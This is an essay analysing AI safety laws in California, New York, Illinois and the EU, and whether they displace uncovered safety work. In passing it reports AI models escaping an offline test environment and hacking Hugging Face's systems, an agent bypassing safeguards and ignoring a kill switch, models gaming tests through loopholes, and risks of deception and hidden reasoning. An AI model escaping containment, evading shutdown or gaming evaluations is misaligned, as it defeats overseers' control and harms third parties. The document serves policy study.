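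### Which risks and incidents count

SB 53's main duties concern catastrophic risk, which it defines narrowly as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

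Many serious harms fall outside this definition. If a model gave thousands of people dangerous medical advice and 200 of them died, the deaths would not come from a single incident, and bad advice is not one of the three behaviours. But SB 53 leaves existing duties and legal remedies in place, so a developer that follows it can still be sued for the harm it causes.

By the time it releases a new model, a large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of any outside evaluators. It may withhold details to protect trade secrets or security. It must also report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

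Legislators narrowed the definition of an incident before the bill passed. Theft of model weights and loss of control over a model now count only if they result in death or injury. Deception by a model can count without causing harm, but only if the model uses it to get around the developer's controls and the risk of catastrophe clearly rises. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

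A serious warning sign could therefore go unreported. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), OpenAI reported that a research model used only inside the company had the largest confirmed role. If a similar break-in hurt nobody and caused less than $1 billion in damage, SB 53 would require the developer to report it only if the model had deceived the developer in the way the law describes.

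### Faster reporting in New York and audits in Illinois

New York and Illinois have largely copied California's AI law. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the three laws, which use the same thresholds for computing power and revenue and define catastrophic risk the same way.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
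|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration with the state | Not required | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

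Earlier drafts of New York's law were stronger in some ways. They included outside audits and whistleblower protection, but the final version has neither, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final law does include a section on rulemaking, as the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shows, so officials may be able to add detail without a new law.

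Illinois went further in July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the first US law to require outside audits of large AI developers. From 2028, each company must hire an independent auditor every year. The company and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the company can't make payment depend on the result. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives auditors access to all the materials they reasonably need, including full versions of documents that the public sees only in part. The company must publish the audit report but may redact it where the law allows.

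The auditor decides whether the company has substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own framework. The audit should make it harder for a company to publish a reassuring summary of worrying test results. But the auditor doesn't have to judge whether the framework is good enough to keep the public safe. A company can pass by promising little and doing it, but may have to explain where it fell short if it promises a lot and does most of it. Audits could therefore improve compliance while making companies more careful about what they promise.

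Good auditors may also be scarce at first. Latham & Watkins expects that traditional auditors will often lack expertise in AI safety, and that safety researchers may lack auditing experience or be too close to the companies.

All three laws apply to companies that train frontier models, but not to companies that only build applications on someone else's model, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains for New York. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, a weak rule on the application company could backfire, but a rule on the model maker alone never did. This suggests that the states chose the safer place to put the duty, although the analysis assumed that rules set a fixed level of safety, and these laws don't.

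### Europe requires more of the work itself

The EU AI Act goes further than the state laws by directly requiring some safety work. Since August 2025 it has placed extra duties on companies that offer general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model carries such risk if training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

Under Article 55 of the Act, these companies must evaluate their models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and the equipment they run on from attack. The European Commission's AI Office enforces these duties. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test models itself and seek fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion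 in revenue could face a fine of up to $600 million.

The Act gives little detail, so the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) supplies it. The Code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Others, such as Meta, which declined to sign in 2025, have to show compliance another way.

The Code's Safety and Security chapter names four risks that signatories must always examine. Three resemble the American ones: help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The fourth is large-scale harmful manipulation of people. A signatory must also look for other systemic risks, write a safety framework and send the AI Office a report on each model. It must normally use outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available.

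Signatories also agree not to go ahead with a model unless its systemic risks are acceptable. But each company sets its own criteria for what is acceptable, so in Europe too, companies partly write their own rules. The AI Office can challenge a weak framework, though, whereas an Illinois auditor mainly checks whether a company followed its own framework.

California's law requires companies to publish their disclosures, while in the EU the disclosures go directly to regulators, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The EU has more powerful regulators and larger fines, but campaigners in California can see more of what companies have promised. This gives California one advantage, because the pulp mills discussed earlier responded to public pressure as well as fines.

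### Models that never leave the company

A developer often uses its most capable models internally before releasing them, for example to write code or help with research. It never releases some models. A model used internally can still cause serious harm, as the Hugging Face break-in showed, and customers don't see what precautions the company took.

SB 53 originally would have made developers publish their risk assessments for internal models. The final amendments removed this requirement, but large developers must still send summaries of the assessments to the Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. The Office must keep the summaries confidential, and they are exempt from California's public records law.

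The framework must also describe how the company manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets round human oversight. But the law requires a summary of "any assessment" and doesn't specify when the company must do one. The company's promises in its framework therefore largely determine what officials receive. Illinois has copied this arrangement, except that its agency must agree to a different schedule.

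It is disputed whether the EU AI Act covers models that companies use internally but never release. Andrš argues that it may, and that companies cannot assume it doesn't. She thinks the question is especially important if AI systems become able to create new versions of themselves, because much of that work would happen inside the company.

The text of the Act supports both sides. Its duties apply to companies that place a model on the EU market, and it excludes research, testing and development before that point. But Article 55 refers to risks that arise from a model's development as well as its sale or use. The Act's introductory notes exempt a company's own model used for purely internal processes, but only if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights.

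Whether a model is exempt may then depend largely on what "essential" means. A model that answers staff questions about holiday leave is clearly exempt, but one that writes most of the code for the company's next public product might not be. A model meant only for internal use could also affect people's rights if it broke into another organisation.

If the Act does not cover unreleased models, its duties would give companies some reason to delay releasing a model while still using it themselves. Most products earn nothing until they are sold, but an AI developer can use an unreleased model to speed up its own research and so stay ahead of its rivals.

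### Voluntary audits and promises

California signed two more laws about AI auditors in September 2026, and neither requires developers to do any safety work. The signed text of *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", groups with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, presents this as a first-in-the-nation framework for outside assessments. But the law explicitly does not require developers to hire such an organisation or undergo an audit.

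The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the original version of the bill, which would have given developers civil immunity for harm caused by a model if they volunteered to have it certified by an approved private body. This immunity would have been the full defence discussed earlier.

The signed law dropped the immunity. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, the developer's audit under the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer that ignored an obvious danger could still lose. No one knows how much weight judges and juries will give an audit, and a clean one might help a developer considerably. But developers can still be sued, which gives them a reason to do more than the auditor requires.

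The second law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. By January 2029 the state must set up a public registry, and from then on only registered auditors may conduct audits covered by the law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). They can't audit a company if a financial or business relationship would be expected to impair their independence, and they can't negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. An earlier version would have made them wait 12 months after the audit before taking a job there. Without that wait, an auditor who hopes to work for an AI developer has more reason to stay on good terms with it.

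The US federal government has relied on voluntary measures. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary government review of new frontier models, according to Latham & Watkins. In September he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). A company that breaks the accord faces no legal penalty, though its reputation may suffer, especially if the other five companies comply.

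Federal law could also replace much of what the states require. SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it. Illinois will let developers follow an equivalent federal rule instead of its own, but only if that rule also includes independent audits.

### The work that no rule requires

The table below shows how the European rules and the three state laws treat different kinds of safety work. "Required" means a developer must do the work. "Disclosed" means a developer must explain its approach and then follow it, so the developer largely sets its own standard. The European column assumes the developer has signed the Code. The table leaves out SB 813, AB 1405 and the White House accord because none of them legally requires developers to do this work.

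| Kind of safety work | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for named catastrophic risks | Required | Disclosed |
| Managing models used only inside the company | Disputed | Disclosed, but only officials see the assessments |
| Containing models during testing and training | Required in part | Disclosed in part |
| Security of model weights | Required | Disclosed |
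| Keeping a model's reasoning readable | Absent, though the Code suggests it | Absent |
| Time allowed for testing | Required, but with no general deadline or minimum in the Act | Absent |
| Spending on alignment research | Absent | Absent |
| Harms below the catastrophic threshold | Required in part | Mostly absent |

Containment means keeping a model out of systems it is not supposed to access. The Code covers some of this, because its security measures treat the model as an insider threat that might try to copy its own weights out of the company. The state laws cover it only where a framework deals with internal models that evade human oversight. It isn't clear that this includes a model that escapes from a test or a training run.

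Readable reasoning is a newer concern. Many AI models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers can search these steps for signs of deception. Some training methods could make the steps less informative or teach a model to hide its intentions. The Code mentions tools for seeing into a model's reasoning among the safeguards a company might use. No rule in the table stops a developer from adopting a faster method that makes the reasoning unreadable.

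The state laws also don't specify how long testing should last. A developer that planned a month of tests could run the same tests in a week, with less chance to investigate odd results, and still comply unless it had promised more time in its framework. The Code is better here because it calls for companies to give evaluators enough time, but a company and a regulator may disagree about what is enough.

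The simplest gap is in alignment research. A developer could close its entire alignment team without breaking any of these laws, unless it had promised to keep one. European regulators might object if this left the company unable to reduce a systemic risk, but they would have to connect the research to that risk, which is hard because research often takes years to produce benefits.

For smaller harms, the EU requires reports of serious incidents that involve even a single death, while the state laws require a report of a death or injury only in a few situations, such as when a developer loses control of a model. Ordinary laws on negligence, fraud and product safety still apply to harms that these rules leave out, but they usually take effect after someone has been hurt.

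These laws are strongest on work that a company can easily document, such as tests, security measures and incident reports. They cover little of the work that is slow or hard to measure, such as alignment research. Tests can't replace that research, because even when a test shows that a model behaves badly, someone still has to find out why and how to fix it.

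## Have AI developers cut the safety work that no rule requires?

Leading AI developers have dropped some safety promises since 2025, but nobody has shown that AI rules caused this. It would be evidence of displacement if, after a rule was introduced, the developers it binds did more of the safety work it requires and cut their other safety work more than developers it doesn't bind. A cut that came before any rule, or that every developer made, suggests race pressure instead.

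This is hard to test because the largest American developers came under the same rules at about the same time, which leaves no similar group outside the rules to compare them with. The EU's duties for the most capable models began in August 2025, and California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Developers also rarely publish how many people or how much computing power they devote to work such as alignment research. Much of the evidence is therefore about what companies promised, which may be more or less than what they did.

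### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for limiting catastrophic risks, in September 2023. The company described it as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in late February, no longer contains that commitment. It separates the safeguards that Anthropic plans to adopt whatever its rivals do from stronger ones that it recommends to the whole industry but won't commit to alone.

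The change came less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, so the order of events is consistent with displacement. But Anthropic's stated reasons point to race pressure. The company argued that if it paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic (2026) added in its announcement that governments had acted slowly and that the strongest safeguards might be impossible without collective action. Semafor reported that one executive had told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Companies don't always give their real reasons, but the ones Anthropic gave amount to a complaint that the rules do too little to hold back its rivals.

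Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic also kept all its existing safeguards and weakened only its promises about future ones. For example, protecting model weights from theft by hostile governments is now only a recommendation to the industry. Anthropic also no longer promises that, once a model can do the work of a junior AI researcher, it will argue in writing that it has reduced the risks to acceptable levels. Dropping that promise is closer to a cut in safety work, although Anthropic's new Risk Reports may include some of the same analysis.

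Anthropic's old promise was weaker than it looked, because a footnote allowed the company to lower its safeguards if rivals didn't adopt similar ones. The company also had a reason not to declare that a model had reached a danger threshold, since that would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first, but decided that honesty about these limits was better than a promise Anthropic wouldn't keep.

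Anthropic has also taken on new work by committing to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its riskiest internal models as well as its public ones. According to Williams and Freund, the reports contain broadly the same information that SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice require companies to give officials. This is a small sign that required safety work can make voluntary work easier, since a company that has to prepare an analysis for officials can publish a fuller version with little extra effort.

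Anthropic now publishes a list of safety goals too, including some for alignment, but the goals aren't binding. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have committed to a minimum level of staff or investment for them. That commitment would also have let outsiders check whether the work later shrank.

### Cuts that came before the rules

Some changes can't be displacement, because companies made them before the main rules applied. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for testing new models from months to days. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation, so less time did not necessarily mean fewer tests. But people still need time to investigate odd results.

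Developers had also begun to let themselves relax their safeguards if rivals lacked them. In 2023 Anthropic's policy allowed this only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The October 2024 version allowed it whenever another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI added a similar clause to its framework in April 2025. Under such clauses, the least careful developer can lower the standard at all the others, which supporters of a safety floor want to prevent.

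By mid-2026, four of the largest developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) had weakened or dropped pledges to pause, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of ratings from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks. These companies and xAI had also published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached.

AI companies have weakened their safety pledges as their paperwork has grown, but spending on paperwork can't explain the weaker pledges to pause, because such a pledge costs almost nothing until a company has to honour it. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a voluntary system that began to erode before governments had a durable alternative in place, which implies that the problem is too little regulation.

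Companies copy good practices as well as bad ones. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's within months of its first version, and 11 companies have now done so. The 2026 version commits Anthropic to make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguard if it can do so at no greater cost. Anthropic also promises to delay a very powerful model if it has a clear lead and can't yet make a strong case that the risk is contained. But because the promise depends on that lead, it applies only when competitive pressure is weak.

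### Did OpenAI follow its own framework?

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI at least twice in 2026 of breaking SB 53 by not following its own framework. The first complaint, which Fortune (2026) reported in February, concerned the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI was treating the model as high-risk for cybersecurity as a precaution, though it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. The Midas Project argued that this classification required safeguards against the model deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI released it without them. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but admitted the wording was ambiguous.

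The second complaint came in September. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported the group's claim that OpenAI had promised to publish risk assessments, including for loss of control over a model, but had not published them for its Astra models.

These are a campaign group's accusations, not court findings. If they are right, they would suggest that enforcement is weak or that promises are too vague. Even then, they wouldn't be evidence of displacement, because a developer that breaks its framework is failing to do work the rules cover. OpenAI's February reply also shows how vague wording helps a developer, since a precise promise would have left the company much less room to argue.

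### When the test is the danger

The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 had first escaped from a test environment that was meant to be offline. OpenAI later disclosed that its agents had also interacted in unexpected ways with the websites of two US government agencies, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* describes another case, in which an agent bypassed several safeguards and didn't respond to a "kill switch".

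These were failures of containment, which the state laws cover only in part. Testing for dangerous abilities is covered work, but a test can itself cause harm if the model gets out. A partial rule that led to more testing without better containment could therefore increase the risk. In the five-developer example, by contrast, covered work without uncovered work was useless but never harmful.

But there is no evidence that the rules caused these failures. OpenAI tested models for dangerous abilities long before any law required it to, and outsiders don't know what it spent on containment before and after SB 53. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented its own safeguards against misaligned models used inside the company. The Midas Project had asked about the same kind of safeguards in February. If the experts are right, OpenAI failed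 to do some of the work it had promised.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), he called the Hugging Face attack the predictable result of a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. That explanation is close to race pressure. The California Attorney General's Office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments". These are one side's claims in a lawsuit. The suit alleges a public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices, and general laws like these can apply to work that AI rules don't mention.

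### Pauses that no rule required

Developers also slowed down several times in 2026 when no safety floor required it, as far as has been reported. In August OpenAI said it had paused some internal work on Astra until it could add stronger security controls, and that tighter standards for testing and training had required "substantial engineering work" and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" (Fortune, 2026). It later paused training after the agent bypassed its safeguards, and shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic paused some higher-risk training, and in November it announced the six-week delay and the staff moves described at the start.

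This was more than the companies had promised. By mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both said they supported having the option to slow down or pause. But according to the Future of Life Institute, they wanted several well-resourced companies in different countries to stop at the same time on terms everyone could verify, and no company offered to go first. A few months later, each company held back some of its own work without such a deal. Competitive pressure therefore did not prevent every costly delay.

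Public exposure probably explains much of this. OpenAI's August pause came after the Hugging Face attack became public. Over the following months, Bonta subpoenaed the company, then sued it, and Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop its frontier work unless outsiders oversaw it. Like the managers of the pulp mills, OpenAI's executives had reason to fear lawsuits, new laws and public anger more than the fines under existing law.

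The companies may also have learned from the incidents that their models were more dangerous than they had thought, which would be a good reason to slow down even if nobody outside knew. The two explanations make different predictions about problems that outsiders can't see. OpenAI's own review uncovered its contacts with government websites, and the company says it notified the organisations affected. This slightly supports the learning explanation, although a company under investigation also has good reason to disclose problems before someone else finds them. Anthropic's delay was partly for alignment work, which is harder to explain as a response to embarrassment over security.

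The known delays were also short. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, and Zvi reports in *AI #195* that it is level with Anthropic's latest Claude Fable model on one index of capabilities. A leading developer may be able to delay a release by a few weeks without falling behind, but not by a year.

OpenAI also proposed that California expand its requirements. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control systems company, told Fortune that competitors might lack OpenAI's resources to absorb the costs. This is the level-playing-field argument again, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company acting on it mainly wants to make its rivals safer or to weaken them.

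### What independent ratings show

The Future of Life Institute has published four editions of its AI Safety Index since December 2024. Outside experts grade each company using public documents and the company's answers to a survey. In the first edition, Anthropic received a C, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a D+, according to UNU.

Later editions also give numerical scores, on a scale where an A is worth 4. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in July, the leaders were Anthropic with 2.64, OpenAI with 2.10 and Google DeepMind with 1.76. By December their scores had risen to 2.67, 2.31 and 2.08, according to the institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). In July 2026 they slipped slightly, to 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01.

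The grades for each category are a better test of displacement. The table compares grades from December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, with those from July 2026.

| Category | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | B to C+ | B to C+ | C+ to C+ | D to D+ | D to D- |
| Safety frameworks | C+ to B- | C+ to C+ | C+ to C | D+ to C- | D+ to D |
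| Information sharing | A- to B+ | B to B- | C to B- | D- to D+ | C to D |
| Governance and accountability | B- to B | C+ to C | C- to C- | D to D+ | D to F |
| Current harms | C+ to B- | C- to C | C to C | D+ to D- | F to F |
| Existential safety | D to D+ | D to D+ | D to D | F to F | F to F |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's grades fell for risk assessment, which SB 53 addresses directly, and rose slightly for existential safety, which includes technical safety research. We'd expect the opposite if the law had drawn effort away from safety work it doesn't cover.

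The comparison between countries doesn't fit displacement either. From December to July, the average overall score fell by 0.08 among the five American companies in the table and by 0.30 among three Chinese ones (Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek). If American state laws were displacing safety work, the American companies' scores should have fallen more than the Chinese companies' scores.

I wouldn't put much weight on either comparison. A few experts who weigh the evidence differently could easily move a grade by one step. The experts also judge companies against an absolute standard, so a company that does the same work on a more dangerous model may get a lower grade. The existential safety category mixes research with strategy and monitoring. A company that already has an F can't get a lower grade. The evidence for the latest edition stops in early June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack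 and the pauses that followed.

Two companies illustrate how little can be inferred from a rule about the safety work outside it. xAI published a fuller framework, yet reviewers found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team. It may never have had one, so this doesn't show that it cut one. Mistral is based in the EU, which has the strictest rules, but it came last of the nine companies. This was its first rating, so there is no earlier score to compare.

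Another set of ratings measures how models behave. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in December 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports how often models in the tracker's tests exploited a loophole to score well without doing the task. GPT-6.2 Astra did so 0.8 percent of the time, compared with 50.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Developers that face many of the same laws can evidently get very different results. The tracker has only one edition so far, but later ones could show whether models get worse on problems that the laws don't mention.

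### An AI race in an experiment

Real developers face many pressures at once, so researchers have also studied AI races in a simplified game. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 338 people recruited online each played a company racing against one other company. In every round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and paid more in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds and was designed to last nine on average, but players didn't know when it would end. The leader at the end won 100 units of the game's currency, compared with the 0.6 to 2.4 units paid each round.

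Unsafe choices also created a risk that the winner would suffer a setback and lose everything. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, and each player's risk rose with their share of Unsafe choices. For example, a player in the 60 percent group who chose Unsafe in six of nine rounds and won had a 40 percent chance of losing everything.

The researchers registered two main predictions in advance, and the results supported neither. Players who faced a maximum risk of 90 percent did not choose Unsafe significantly less often than those who faced 60 percent. A player's general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either.

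The paper's main findings come from exploratory analysis, which is more likely to turn up patterns by chance. The clearest finding is that players responded to their opponents. Among players who were level with their opponent and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe.

The effect of falling behind is less certain than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third, but this result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The estimates point slightly the other way for players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, where larger leads were associated with more Unsafe choices.

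Every player also had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much more careful people would be without one. The game required no minimum level of safety, and a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. The experiment is therefore modest evidence about race pressure and no evidence about displacement.

Anthropic's policy of matching careful rivals, but not committing to the strongest safeguards alone, resembles a strategy in the paper's computer model that starts with Safe and then copies the opponent. In the main simulation, that strategy did best when the maximum risk was 90 percent, but choosing Unsafe every time was better when it was 10 percent. So a developer may keep to a policy like Anthropic's only when it has a lot to lose from its own mistakes.

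### Which effects have appeared in AI?

No one has confirmed a case of displacement in AI so far, but that is only mildly reassuring. SB 53 adds so little work for large developers that we would be unlikely to see displacement under it, even if a more demanding rule would displace a lot of research.

The ceiling effect is more plausible, though also unproven. Anthropic handles its SB 53 duties in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. The threat of fines gives any developer a reason to keep the promises in its legal document modest and put more ambitious ones elsewhere. Anthropic says it keeps the documents separate so that its main policy can focus on the risks it considers most important. It revised that policy four more times between February and July 2026. If its voluntary promises gradually shrank to match the legal ones, that would be good evidence of a ceiling effect.

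The record contains no clear example of risk compensation, in which a developer makes its models safer and then uses them more riskily because of it. In the best-documented changes of 2026, stronger safeguards followed an accident. Nor has anyone shown that SB 53 made rivals compete harder on speed. Developers released new models quickly in 2026, but they were already doing so before the law took effect.

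Researchers may get better evidence by comparing developers just above and just below the laws' thresholds, before and after the New York and Illinois laws take effect. There may be only a handful of such companies, and the comparison would work only if they disclosed how many people worked on safety and what those people did.

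## Can rules be written so that less escapes them?

Lawmakers can reduce displacement without listing every useful kind of safety work. For example, they can make a company justify its overall level of risk, keep it from knowing what regulators will test, or reduce what it gains by going faster. Other industries have tried most of these ideas, with mixed results.

### Making the company argue that it is safe

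In July 1988, workers on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, started a pump without knowing that a maintenance crew had removed its safety valve. The resulting leak led to explosions and a fire that killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, found that the system for telling each shift about the previous shift's unfinished work had broken down. He also found that government inspections had been too superficial to reveal this.

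The rules at the time largely told operators what equipment to install. In 1990 Cullen recommended that each operator instead submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the operator has identified and controlled the major hazards. Britain adopted this system in 1992. An operator now can't run a platform until the regulator accepts its safety case.

The operator has a general duty, which is a legal duty to keep risk acceptably low by whatever means are needed. It must show that it has made the risk as low as reasonably practicable. In British law, this means a company must take a precaution unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. For a precaution that would reduce expected harm by $20 million, the company would clearly have to pay $10 million, and probably $25 million, but not $500 million.

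A safety case can protect safety work that rules leave out, because it has no fixed list of required measures. An AI developer that wanted to close its alignment team would have to explain why the risk was still low enough without it.

British waters have not had another platform disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha, and serious oil and gas leaks fell by about half between the mid-1990s and the early 2010s. But technology also improved, and every platform came under the new system at about the same time, so there is no comparison group. In 2007 the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulated the platforms, reported that inspections of nearly 100 installations had found many operators letting the maintenance of safety-critical equipment slip, even though their safety cases had been accepted.

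A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing 14 people. Its safety case, finished the year before, should have revealed the danger. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe and treated the work as paperwork. Nancy Leveson's *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) argues that safety cases in general have this weakness, because people asked to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is.

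AI risks are also harder to estimate than offshore ones, because offshore engineers had decades of records of leaks and fires to work from. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. If they are right, a regulator could reject a careless safety case for an AI model but might not notice that a well-written one was wrong.

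### Are open-ended duties too vague?

The main objection to a general duty is that a company can't know in advance what will satisfy it. Officials get wide discretion, and two inspectors may treat the same conduct differently. A company may waste money on precautions that only impress the regulator, or suffer because it has annoyed an official. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, complained that Amodei's proposals include pages on aligning AI but none on aligning the officials who would control it (Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026)).

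Britain combines the general duty with approved codes of practice. A company that follows a code has normally done enough on the matters it covers, but it can use another method if it shows that this also meets the duty. The codes give companies some certainty, and the general duty still applies to everything they leave out. Regulators can also publish the reasons for their decisions and let companies appeal. Cullen's reforms dealt with one source of bias by moving responsibility for offshore safety away from the government department that also promoted oil production.

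Some uncertainty is useful. *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (Craswell and Calfee, 1986) shows that a company unsure what the law requires may do more than it thinks is necessary, to reduce its chance of being found at fault. The paper mills kept a margin for a similar reason. But if the law is so unclear that extra care barely changes the chance of punishment, the company may do less. A general duty therefore needs a regulator whose judgements companies can roughly predict.

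The objection is strongest for small companies, which can't afford to argue with a regulator. It is weaker for the few frontier developers, which employ many lawyers and understand their models better than anyone else.

### Requiring companies to plan

Another kind of rule requires companies to manage risk without setting an acceptable level of risk. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer (2003) call this *Management-Based Regulation*. A company must study its own hazards, write a plan to deal with them and usually keep records showing it followed the plan. Coglianese and Lazer think this works best when companies differ too much for one set of measures to suit them all and when regulators can't easily measure results. Both conditions hold for AI safety, and California's SB 53 comes close to this design.

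Planning can lead a company to do more of the work that rules don't cover, by making it look for problems it would otherwise have missed. In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?*, Lori Bennear (2007) studied about 31,000 US factories during the 1990s, when 14 states required plans to prevent pollution. Factories in those states cut their toxic releases more than factories elsewhere, though the benefit seemed to fade after about six years. Factories may have found the cheapest improvements when they made their first plans, and found less worth doing in later ones.

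This is encouraging, but the factories also had to publish their toxic releases, so outsiders could see whether a plan had worked. Nobody publishes a comparable figure for most AI risks. Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could write requirements for a risk report that would be hard for a reluctant developer such as xAI or Meta to game.

### Keeping companies liable

If complying with a rule doesn't excuse a company from liability, a court can still hold it responsible for neglecting work that the rule left out. Amodei's proposals would preserve this kind of liability, but he rejects the view that liability alone is enough. The federal government is considering how existing liability laws could apply to AI companies, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

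Liability led American anaesthetists to look for causes of harm that no regulator had listed. They paid very high premiums for malpractice insurance in the early 1980s, so their professional society began to study insurers' records of past claims. Many of the patients had stopped getting enough oxygen, which better monitoring could have caught. In 1986 the society adopted national standards for monitoring patients, and both serious injuries and premiums later fell. Liability doesn't explain the whole improvement, because better monitors were arriving anyway.

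The anaesthetists could learn from many past claims, but an AI developer might cause one enormous accident with no warning. Victims would also struggle to prove that the accident happened because the company had cancelled a research project three years earlier. Liability therefore suits frequent, traceable harms better than catastrophes.

### Tests that companies can't prepare for

A company that knows exactly what a regulator will test can neglect everything else. The regulator can change the test, as IIHS did when it started rating the passenger's side, or keep part of it secret.

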